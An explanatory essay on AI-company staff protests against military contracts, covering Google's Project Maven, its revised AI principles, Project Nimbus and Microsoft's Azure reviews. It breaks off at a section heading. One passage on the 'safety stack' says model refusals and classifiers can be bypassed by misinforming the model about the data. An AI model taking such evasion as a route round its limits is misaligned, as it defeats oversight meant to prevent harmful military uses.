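# Staff objections to how AI is sold and released, and how companies defuse them

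## Why a company might have to listen to its staff

In early 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a memo to more than 2,000 employees about the company's dispute with the US military. Palantir, a contractor that builds data software for armed forces and government agencies, had offered Anthropic a program that would supposedly block certain uses of Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Amodei thought Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was "some unhappy employees" and that Anthropic needed something to placate them.

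Since 2018, when Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, people who build AI systems have signed petitions, refused assignments, talked to journalists and resigned over what their employers sell and to whom. Most of these disputes concern military customers, above all the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025. Others concern the release of models that staff think unsafe. The employers include Google and its London-based AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Some protests have changed a contract or a product, while others led the company to produce a new principle, committee or tool that didn't change what the customer did.

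It isn't obvious why a company should listen to its staff about how it sells AI. An ordinary employment contract gives engineers a salary, but no say in who the company's customers are.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what is happening in a firm, an organisation or a country can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or speak up and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members more likely to stay and speak up.

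For an AI engineer, exit means resigning, often to join a competitor. Voice can be a petition, an awkward question at a staff meeting or a refusal to work on a project. A loyal engineer stays and argues because she thinks the company is worth correcting, though loyalty can also keep her quiet for a while. Hirschman observed that immigrants to the United States, who had sacrificed a lot to get in, put off admitting doubts about the country, then spoke up with unusual force when they could no longer suppress them. Something similar seems plausible for people who joined an AI laboratory because they believed in it.

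Sofia Liguori's story illustrates all of this. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, and thought of it as "a dream company". Then she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to the Israeli military. In April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working, using up sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human".

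Hirschman thought that people who make a show of leaving, as in this case, are closer to using voice. Most of the emigrants he described, by contrast, left their villages without any thought of improving them, and soon stopped caring what happened there. An engineer has good reason to leave noisily. An emigrant gets away from the bad village, but an engineer who believes that her employer's technology will make war more brutal will still live in a world with that technology wherever she works next.

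Speaking out can be risky for staff, though. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, Liguori told the BBC that she is in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that people at the company fear for their careers if they speak out. Google responded that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

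Resignations hurt AI companies more than most. Few people can do the most advanced work, and those who do it know a good deal about how the systems behave that nobody has written down. Rivals are also eager to hire them, so a departure can strengthen a competitor as well as weaken the company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how competition for the scarce top researchers in 2025 pushed pay packages for a very few of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

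Staff objections carry weight because staff can quit. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of the company's researchers had openly criticised it. It is hard to know how much the criticism influenced the decision, since executives were also adapting to a wider political backlash against AI. The shortage of AI talent also protects a few famous researchers far better than it protects an engineer the company can replace in a month.

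Resignations also weaken the objectors' side. Hirschman's examples included the Nigerian railways, where the customers who cared most about quality went elsewhere. Their leaving did not improve the service, and it removed the people most likely to complain. He saw the same danger when an organisation loses its most valuable members. If the ten engineers most troubled by a military contract all resign, the company loses their work but faces less opposition from the remaining staff.

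### What the approval of staff is worth

A company can lose its employees' assumption that the work is acceptable long before anyone resigns. Management scholars study this assumption as legitimacy. The standard definition, from Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) quotes this definition, then offers a shorter one that keeps "appropriateness" and drops "desirable", which invites confusion with reputation and status.

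Two things in the definition matter for AI companies. Legitimacy is a perception, so a company can have it while doing harm and lose it while doing none. And it is relative to a group: generals, shareholders and research staff may judge the same contract by quite different norms. Internal legitimacy is the belief among a company's own staff that what it does is acceptable. (Some management research uses the phrase more narrowly, for the approval that one unit of a firm gets from the other units.)

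Suchman distinguished three grounds for such a belief. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval, and cognitive legitimacy on a thing making sense and being taken for granted. An engineer may accept a military contract because her shares are rising, because she thinks democracies need good weapons, or because she has never thought to ask who the customers are.

Management is most comfortable when nobody questions the company's conduct. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of organisation: those that people accept without thinking, those that people have recently examined and found proper, those whose conduct is under debate, and those that people reject outright. They regard the first kind as more secure than the second. News of a contract can very quickly turn unthinking acceptance into debate. Deephouse and colleagues also expect debate to be unstable,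 because people tend to settle on one verdict or the other. If they are right, executives who face a petition have good reason to want the argument over soon, before people decide against them.

Companies stand to lose freedom of action. An organisation seen as legitimate can choose its products and markets largely without challenge, while one whose legitimacy is disputed has fewer options and is watched more closely. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, some investors wanted a settlement, but by then chief executive Dario Amodei could not appear to give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers", according to a Reuters report quoted by The Decoder.

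A company can also gain approval from outsiders as it loses approval from its staff, or the reverse. *A Process Model of Internal and External Legitimacy* (2013) followed a young creative firm, Orion, over several years and found that the two kinds of approval developed together, with conflict when they fell out of balance. The study covers one small firm in another trade, so it proves little about Google. But a defence contract can create such an imbalance by raising a company's standing in Washington and lowering it among the company's programmers.

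### Calming people and reducing risk

A company that wants its staff to stop objecting can try to change the use of AI that troubles them or change how they feel about it. Management theorists have long made this distinction, and *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* separates substantive from symbolic ways of winning support. Each measure therefore raises two questions: whether it calms the staff and whether it reduces the risk.

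A reassuring measure is a rule, body, tool or statement whose main effect is to calm objectors, whatever it does to the risk. A safeguard makes a harmful use less likely, or makes it more likely that someone will discover and stop it. A measure can be either, both or neither. Suppose a company sells translation software to a police force, and its engineers fear the police will use it to read the private messages of people who aren't suspected of a crime.

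| | The risk falls | The risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff calm down** | An outside auditor reads the force's requests every month, can cut off the service, and reports to the staff. | The company appoints an ethics board of eminent people, who never see a single request. |
| **Staff stay angry** | The company caps the number of messages the force can submit in a day, but a secrecy clause stops it from telling the engineers. | Engineers must watch a video on responsible use. They laugh at it, and the police never see it. |

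The ethics board may do more harm than no response at all, because it has calmed the engineers, whose anger was putting pressure on the company. The secret cap protects people but wins the company no goodwill from its staff, so even well-meaning managers have a reason to put their effort elsewhere.

A company's motives don't determine whether a measure reduces the risk that staff objected to. Executives may sincerely appoint an ethics board that fails to reduce it, and a cynical manager may order an audit only to end a petition and find that it works. Managers can easily mistake calm among staff for reduced risk, because calm is much easier to observe. They can count signatures and resignations within days, but to find out whether the police have stopped reading innocent people's messages, somebody has to look at what the police are doing.

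### From the model to the military user

It is hard for the people who build a model to see how it is used, because a long supply chain separates them from its users. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, answers almost any kind of request, so the same model can summarise a novel or a stack of intelligence reports.

The AI company trains the model. The model needs a large number of specialised chips to run on, usually in the data centres of a cloud company, which rents out computing power. A contractor builds an application around the model. The application fetches the customer's data, passes it to the model with a question, and shows the answer to an analyst or a planner. For secret work, all of this happens on a classified network, which is closed to the public and largely closed to the supplier.

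Fortune wrote in February 2026 that no other big commercial AI company had until then won Pentagon approval for its models, which Anthropic had done through a partnership with Palantir. According to The Decoder, the US military used Claude extensively inside Maven, a Palantir system, during the Iran war that year.

The route can be shorter, since Google owns both a model and a cloud, and an AI company can sign with the Pentagon directly. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Department of War named eight companies in agreements on the use of AI on classified networks. 王 lists the suppliers as Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. Some make models, some rent out data centres, and Nvidia makes the chips, so a protest at any one company affects only part of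 the route.

A company that wants to enforce a red line (a use it says it will not permit, such as mass domestic surveillance) can put the limit in several places.

A supplier can explicitly forbid a use in the contract, and a breach can give it grounds to withdraw. But the contract doesn't physically prevent that use, and a supplier that can't see how the system is used won't know about a breach. Some contracts instead include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use the system for anything the law allows.

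The company can also train the model to refuse. A refusal takes effect immediately, even on a network the company cannot access. Its weakness is that a model has little information beyond the text it is given. In the memo, Amodei pointed out that a model can't determine whether a human will check its output before anyone acts on it, or whether the data it is analysing come from Americans or foreigners. He wrote that getting past a refusal is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data". He was attacking a competitor's safeguards, but the argument applies equally to Claude.

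A third place is a classifier, a separate program that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks any that look forbidden. A company can adjust it without retraining the model, and it can check for patterns across many requests where the model may process only one. But it works from mostly the same text as the model, so a false description can get past it too. Much also depends on who runs it, who can switch it off, and whether its flags reach anyone with the power to act.

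The remaining limit is human review. Employees or outside inspectors can read the logs, ask the customer about a strange batch of requests, and notice when a tool for planning transport starts producing lists of names. Of all the limits, this one gives the most direct view of how the tool is used, but it is also the hardest to arrange on a classified network, because reviewers need security clearances and the customer's consent. Engineers call the technical measures (the model's training, the classifiers and the monitoring) a safety stack.

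Most employees know the model and the company's published principles, but they usually don't see the contract, the contractor's application or the requests that analysts type, and a colleague with clearance is not allowed to describe them. Even the company may know little about how its AI is used. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and only limited knowledge of how the Pentagon deploys it. Google says that it reviews such contracts by a consistent process and follows its AI principles, but an engineer cannot check whether Kirsch or the company is right.

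## Google and Project Maven, 2018, and what became of the promises

In February 2018, when Google's staff could still learn of a military contract from a company mailing list, they found one for Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. By early June Google had promised to let the contract lapse and had published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. This is the clearest victory staff have won over a military sale of AI, though Google has since taken back much of what it promised.

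### What the software did

The US military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people staring at drone video all day and still missing a lot of what was on it. Project Maven tried to solve this with computer vision, software that picks out objects in an image. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) broke the news of Google's involvement in March 2018. It reported that Maven's first aim was to detect and identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, and that the system also let the military track individuals as they came and went.

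The software examined the video one still at a time and marked the objects it recognised. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that when the team tried the algorithms in Somalia, the marks initially flickered on and off because the software would find an object in one still and miss it in the next. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They returned to it after some retuning, and eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

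Maven's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted Google as a supplier more than any other company. He approached DeepMind and got no reply, then failed to interest Google Brain, the company's other AI research group. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. He hoped it would build the algorithms and a map display for commanders, which Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war".

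The dispute was mainly over whether this counted as work on weapons. A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a human to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only". But Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) pointed out that some drone crews rely on this kind of analysis to identify people to hit with missiles. Even with a human reviewing the images before a strike, the software influences what that person looks at.

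Google also did more than hand over free code. According to an internal timeline quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team visited an Air Force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. The engineers kept improving it with the military and were considering "more challenging use-cases".

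### The revolt

Google signed the contract in September 2017 through a middleman, ECS Federal. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Emails obtained by The Intercept show that executives worried about exposure from the start. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, feared the media would take up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, warned that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms. The company did not do so, and most staff outside the cloud division learned of the deal five months after it was signed.

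Some engineers in the cloud division had by then begun their own protest. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes how a group later known as the "Group of Nine" refused to build an "air gap", which isolates one customer's data and computing on separate hardware. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, told the group he would postpone it. The feature wasn't technically very hard, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. The refusal mattered more as an example, and current and former employees told Bloomberg that it helped set off the larger protests over Maven.

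Those protests centred on a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The total was close to 4,000 in May and had passed 4,000 by the start of June, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They argued that Microsoft and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", citing its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users (Common Dreams, 2018).

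By May, employees had begun to resign. Estimates of how many left range from "a handful" to "dozens", but Gizmodo (2018), which spoke to several of them, reported about a dozen and called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any military work, others to giving software a part in potentially lethal decisions, and several thought that executives had stopped listening. They also wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in a shared internal document. They were resigning in protest, as Hirschman described, and one told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement" available.

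Google's management first defended the project, then tried to stall. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, argued for Maven at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, reported that in April she told employees the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without them. A month later, staff were still waiting for the principles.

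Greene also damaged her case by telling staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. In her email, Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year. She also described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's much larger plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Intercept published these figures on 31 May. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email, which Bloomberg saw, that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and caused more bad press. Staff now knew that the company had given them a false figure for the contract while asking them to trust its account of what the software did.

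Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that on Friday 1 June Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven". She said at the same meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the decision allowed work on it to continue for up to nine more months.

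Giving way cost Google little, since even the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been less than a quarter of one per cent of its 2017 revenue of $110 billion. Many of its top AI researchers were angry because they feared that Maven was the first step towards lethal uses. Bend Bulletin reports that the company's business-minded officials also worried that the protests would lose it further work from the Defense Department. Google was still hoping for the Pentagon's cloud contract when it let Maven go, so it may have ended the dispute partly to protect future sales.

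### "Applications we will not pursue"

Pichai published the promised principles on 7 June 2018. Google set out seven objectives for its AI, including that it should be socially beneficial and accountable to people. It also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy, each with a qualifier.

| Google would not build | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| Technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm" | Technologies with a material risk of harm, where Google believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" |
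| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury | Tools with some other main purpose, and tools that contribute to injury indirectly |
| Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Any surveillance within those norms, which the text does not define |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Technologies with a lawful purpose that a customer puts to an unlawful use |

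Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) fairly described the pledge as vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

It isn't clear that these rules would have excluded Maven. As Google described it, the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and any injury came later, after a human had looked at the images and an officer had ordered a strike. An opponent could reply that picking out a target directly facilitates injury. The wording allowed both readings, and Google decided which applied. Maven would have been much harder to defend under the petition's phrase, "warfare technology", because software built for a military drone programme is hard to describe as anything else.

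Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. But the text gave no outside body the power to apply them and gave staff no right to see a contract. It also left Google free to adapt its approach over time, and a later version of the company's *AI Principles* ended the list of exclusions by saying that the list "may evolve".

### The Pentagon's cloud contract

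On 8 October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract to run much of the Pentagon's computing in the cloud, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes two reasons: the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications.

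Google held only a "moderate" security certification, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher ones, as Firstpost noted. This makes it hard to assess Google's claim that it withdrew on principle, since a company that expects to lose has every incentive to say so. Google also had a commercial objection to the Pentagon's plan to use a single supplier. In a statement quoted by Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, Google said it would have competed for portions of the work if several vendors could have shared it. Black told an interviewer that Google was "heavily pursuing" other Pentagon contracts that allowed this, according to Edwards (2018).

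Still, the ethical reason may have had substance. A company that rents out computing power for ten years can't know in advance what the customer will run on it, which is a real problem if it has just promised not to build certain things. Staff may have contributed to the other reason too. Bloomberg had reported in June that Google might struggle to win portions of JEDI without the air gap, which the Group of Nine had got postponed. Outsiders can't tell how much either form of pressure mattered.

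### Maven without Google

The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers after Google left. PBS reported at the time that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could again compete for the work. Cukor called Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and asked it to build the display he had wanted from Google. Palantir developed a pilot over six months in competition with other firms. Its version became the Maven Smart System, a digital map on which an officer can select a point, take its coordinates and target it.

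By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven, which drew on about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals as well as video. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officers used it to find Russian forces and passed what they found to the Ukrainians. They also called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to ask for better algorithms. In the Iran war, US Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson cautions that the number isn't necessarily the result of AI, but her reporting found that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, was speeding up decisions.

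The usual argument against staff protests is that another company takes the contract and the war goes on as before. The evidence here largely supports this, though losing Google may have been part of the reason Maven was, in Manson's words, "extremely shonky" for years after the first trials. Cukor regarded Google as the "A team" and had to start again on the display without it. But the first algorithms also had trouble with old military computers and with terrain they had not been trained on, problems any supplier would have faced.

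The letter made a narrower claim, about what Google should do, and its signatories got most of what they asked for. They also turned out to be right about the programme. Manson writes that Maven's team was trying even at the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles, and she calls the campaigners' concerns "well-founded". Staff could learn very little about where the programme was going from Google's assurance that its own software was for non-offensive uses.

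The public learned less about Maven after the protest than before. According to Lawfare, the programme has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the controversy. Black had named such requests as one way Google's part in Maven might become public.

### How the promises came apart

In 2019 Google announced a council of external advisers on AI ethics to add some outside judgement to its principles, then dissolved it within days. *Google's principles on AI* (greentfrapp, 2019), a blogger's notes on the 2018 text, calls the episode the "ethics board disaster". Google's management continued to interpret the principles by itself.

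Google also made it harder for staff to organise, according to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and has the same surname as the reporter who interviewed her. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports her saying that Google learned from the affair and "very much started to crack down on internal communication", shutting many internal mailing lists and the internal social network. This is one person's account, from someone who left in protest, and Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the article. If she is right, the company closed the kind of channels that had made the revolt possible. Staff had discovered Maven through a mailing list, argued about it on message boards and circulated the petition internally. With such channels closed, fewer people would hear the next objection, so the company would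 have less need to answer it well.

Manson says many technology companies told employees who disliked government work that they could move to another part of the firm. Moving lets an engineer avoid work they object to, but like a resignation, it also leaves the project with one fewer objector.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its promises, the seven objectives and four exclusions, with three broad tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They also wrote that democracies should win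 the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

Only the last of these reasons, competition, has much to do with weapons. The spread of AI explains why a company might want shorter and more general principles, and a framework for managing risk can replace a company's own procedures for testing a product, but neither is a reason to drop a ban on building weapons. The argument from competition is that if the armed forces of democracies will fall behind without the best AI, a supplier may do harm by refusing them. People who accept this would say that Google corrected a mistake. But Google could have made the argument openly, and the post never mentioned that the bans were gone. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post, Fortune (2025) reported.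 *Senators Markey, Merkley, Welch Press Google on Changes to AI Commitments*, from Senator Merkley's office, quotes a letter to Pichai in which the three US senators complained of the same silence.

The revised version of Google's *AI Principles* retains traces of two of the four exclusions. It keeps the weighing of benefits against risks and states that oversight should align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance, which had answered the protest most directly.

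Google's sales had been moving in the same direction. The Next Web lists a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and the supply of Gemini to 3 million Pentagon personnel, and in 2026 the company agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks. The protest kept Google out of Maven and made it wary of defence work for some years, which is more than most petitions achieve. The written promise lasted six years and eight months. Staff had asked Google to draft, publicise and enforce a policy, and it drafted and publicised one. But they had not asked for a say in changing the policy, and Google was able to change it without anyone's consent.

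## Cloud services for the Israeli military: Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 2021 to 2026

When Google gave way to staff objections over Project Maven in 2018, it only had to let a contract run out. In 2021 it signed the Project Nimbus contract, which the customer can extend up to 23 years. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI. Staff have protested against Nimbus since 2021, but it has not visibly changed. Microsoft faced similar protests over services it sold to the Israeli military on its standard terms, and in September 2025 it cut off some of those services.

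### What Google can restrict under Nimbus

Nimbus is worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel and store data there for public bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). The contract forbids them from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. So if Google's management believed the army was misusing the cloud, it could not cut off the army and keep serving civilian ministries without breaking the contract.

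In December 2020, before Google bid for the Project Nimbus contract, company lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which Israel could then change unilaterally. *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (The Intercept, 2024) quotes his email.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal assessment from January 2021 in which Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. Google also noted that it could not restrict what the defence ministry or Shin Bet, the domestic security service, moved to the cloud. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald attributes the warnings to Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants,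 who wrote that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

Google hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to vet the deal, and the consultancy advised it to withhold AI from the Israeli military. Google estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including revenue from private customers, and it went ahead with the deal. By 2022 the defence ministry had access to Google's full range of AI tools.

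Google's lawyers and advisers had therefore raised much the same worry as the protesters later did, and told executives that the company would be badly placed to check. Google publicly described a contract with ordinary limits, but that description does not match the contract documents and internal reports that The Intercept reviewed.

| What Google has said about Nimbus | What the documents provide |
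|---|---|
| Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" | "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply to the cloud services, and Israel's finance ministry keeps them confidential |
| The contract is not directed at sensitive, classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services" | The government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue, and the defence ministry and Shin Bet bring their non-classified work |
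| The Acceptable Use Policy forbids violating people's legal rights | Google's staff saw little risk of a breach, since they took the policy to be mainly about posting harmful content; where terms conflict, the reading that most favours the customer prevails |

The adjusted terms are secret, so they may contain limits that outsiders don't know about. But when reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether a supplier could ever end the service, he replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no". Asked about the discrepancy, Google has repeated that it has been very clear about the contract and that nothing has changed.

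Google gave its staff the same account it gave the public. At a question session in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, how Google was keeping Nimbus consistent with its AI Principles, which then still excluded weapons and some surveillance. Walker replied that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its Acceptable Use Policy and Terms of Service. If the Israeli documents are accurate, the customer had already replaced those rules.

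### The sit-ins of April 2024

The first public protest was an October 2021 letter from workers at Google and Amazon, calling on the companies to leave Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. They stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, so outsiders could not verify the count, as The Times of Israel's *Anonymous Google, Amazon workers decry deal with Israel* noted. The Maven letter had collected about 4,000 signatures. Fear may explain part of the difference, but on these figures most of Google's staff were not protesting Nimbus.

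The protests became more urgent after 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack killed more than 1,100 people in Israel and Israel began its war in Gaza. On 16 April 2024 a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) reported that protesters in New York and California sat in for nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine employees. Google fired 28 people within about a day and more the following week. The campaign said the second round of firings included about 20 people and brought the total to around 50.

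Google said it fired the employees for their conduct. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024), it said "physically impeding other employees' work" and keeping them out of its facilities clearly violated its policies. It also blamed the protest on a long-running campaign by people who mostly didn't work at Google. The campaign called the firings retaliation and said some of those fired had not taken part directly in the protest.

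One of them, a Palestinian-American with family in Gaza, gave his side under the name Oreo in *Ex-Googler and Palestinian-American fired for opposing Project Nimbus speaks out* (Berger, 2024). He said he briefly entered the building for a group photograph, chanted peacefully and held a sign away from the walkways, and was then fired by email without being asked any questions. Google told Berger that every person it fired had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity" and that it had checked this twice. Outsiders can't settle which account is right. But an employee deciding whether to join the next protest would have noticed that, by his account, Oreo was fired just for joining a photograph, chanting and holding a sign.

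SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the dismissed workers also said they had "yet to hear from a single executive" in three years of organising. Two days after the sit-ins, Pichai warned staff in a blog post not to bring political arguments and personal causes to work. Google's management had held debates about Maven in 2018, but it had little to offer those who objected to Nimbus because, according to its own lawyers, it had given up most of its control over the customer in the contract.

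### Microsoft clears itself

The protesters at Microsoft called themselves No Azure for Apartheid, after the company's cloud platform. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two organisers, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, after they held a vigil at its Redmond headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The company said it had acted in line with internal policy.

The following April, employees interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft fired Ibtihal Aboussad, one of the protesters, and told her she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager. It also cut short the notice period of Vaniya Agrawal, who had disrupted another session that day.

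On 15 May 2025, Microsoft published the result of a review (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had heard concerns "from our employees and the public" about media reports that the Israeli military was using its technology to target civilians in Gaza. The company had examined the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in the conflict, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

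Microsoft confirmed that it was selling software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others.

Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran through other providers. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. A reader could fairly conclude that the finding was reliable for activity inside Microsoft's own data centres but meant little for anything outside them.

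The review didn't calm the campaigners. Days later an engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company fired Lopez too.

### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the Guardian's article, which AURDIP reprinted as *'A million calls an hour'*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021 and won his support for a customised, segregated area of the cloud.

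The system started in 2022 and could reportedly process up to a million calls an hour. By July 2025 it held about 11,500 terabytes, or 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and Ireland, according to the summary in SAN's *'A million calls an hour'*. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, including Microsoft staff and Israeli intelligence officials.

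So the archive was inside Microsoft's own data centres, where neither of the admitted blind spots applied. Hasnain's blog post *'A million calls an hour'* quotes a Guardian report that, judging by the documents, Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appeared to know what the unit hoped to achieve.

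Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consultancy. The protests escalated during the review. Current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the Redmond headquarters, and in late August protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft dismissed four employees over these actions, citing serious policy breaches and safety risks.

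On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek said the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, which is more than Microsoft has said publicly.

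### Why the second review found what the first had missed

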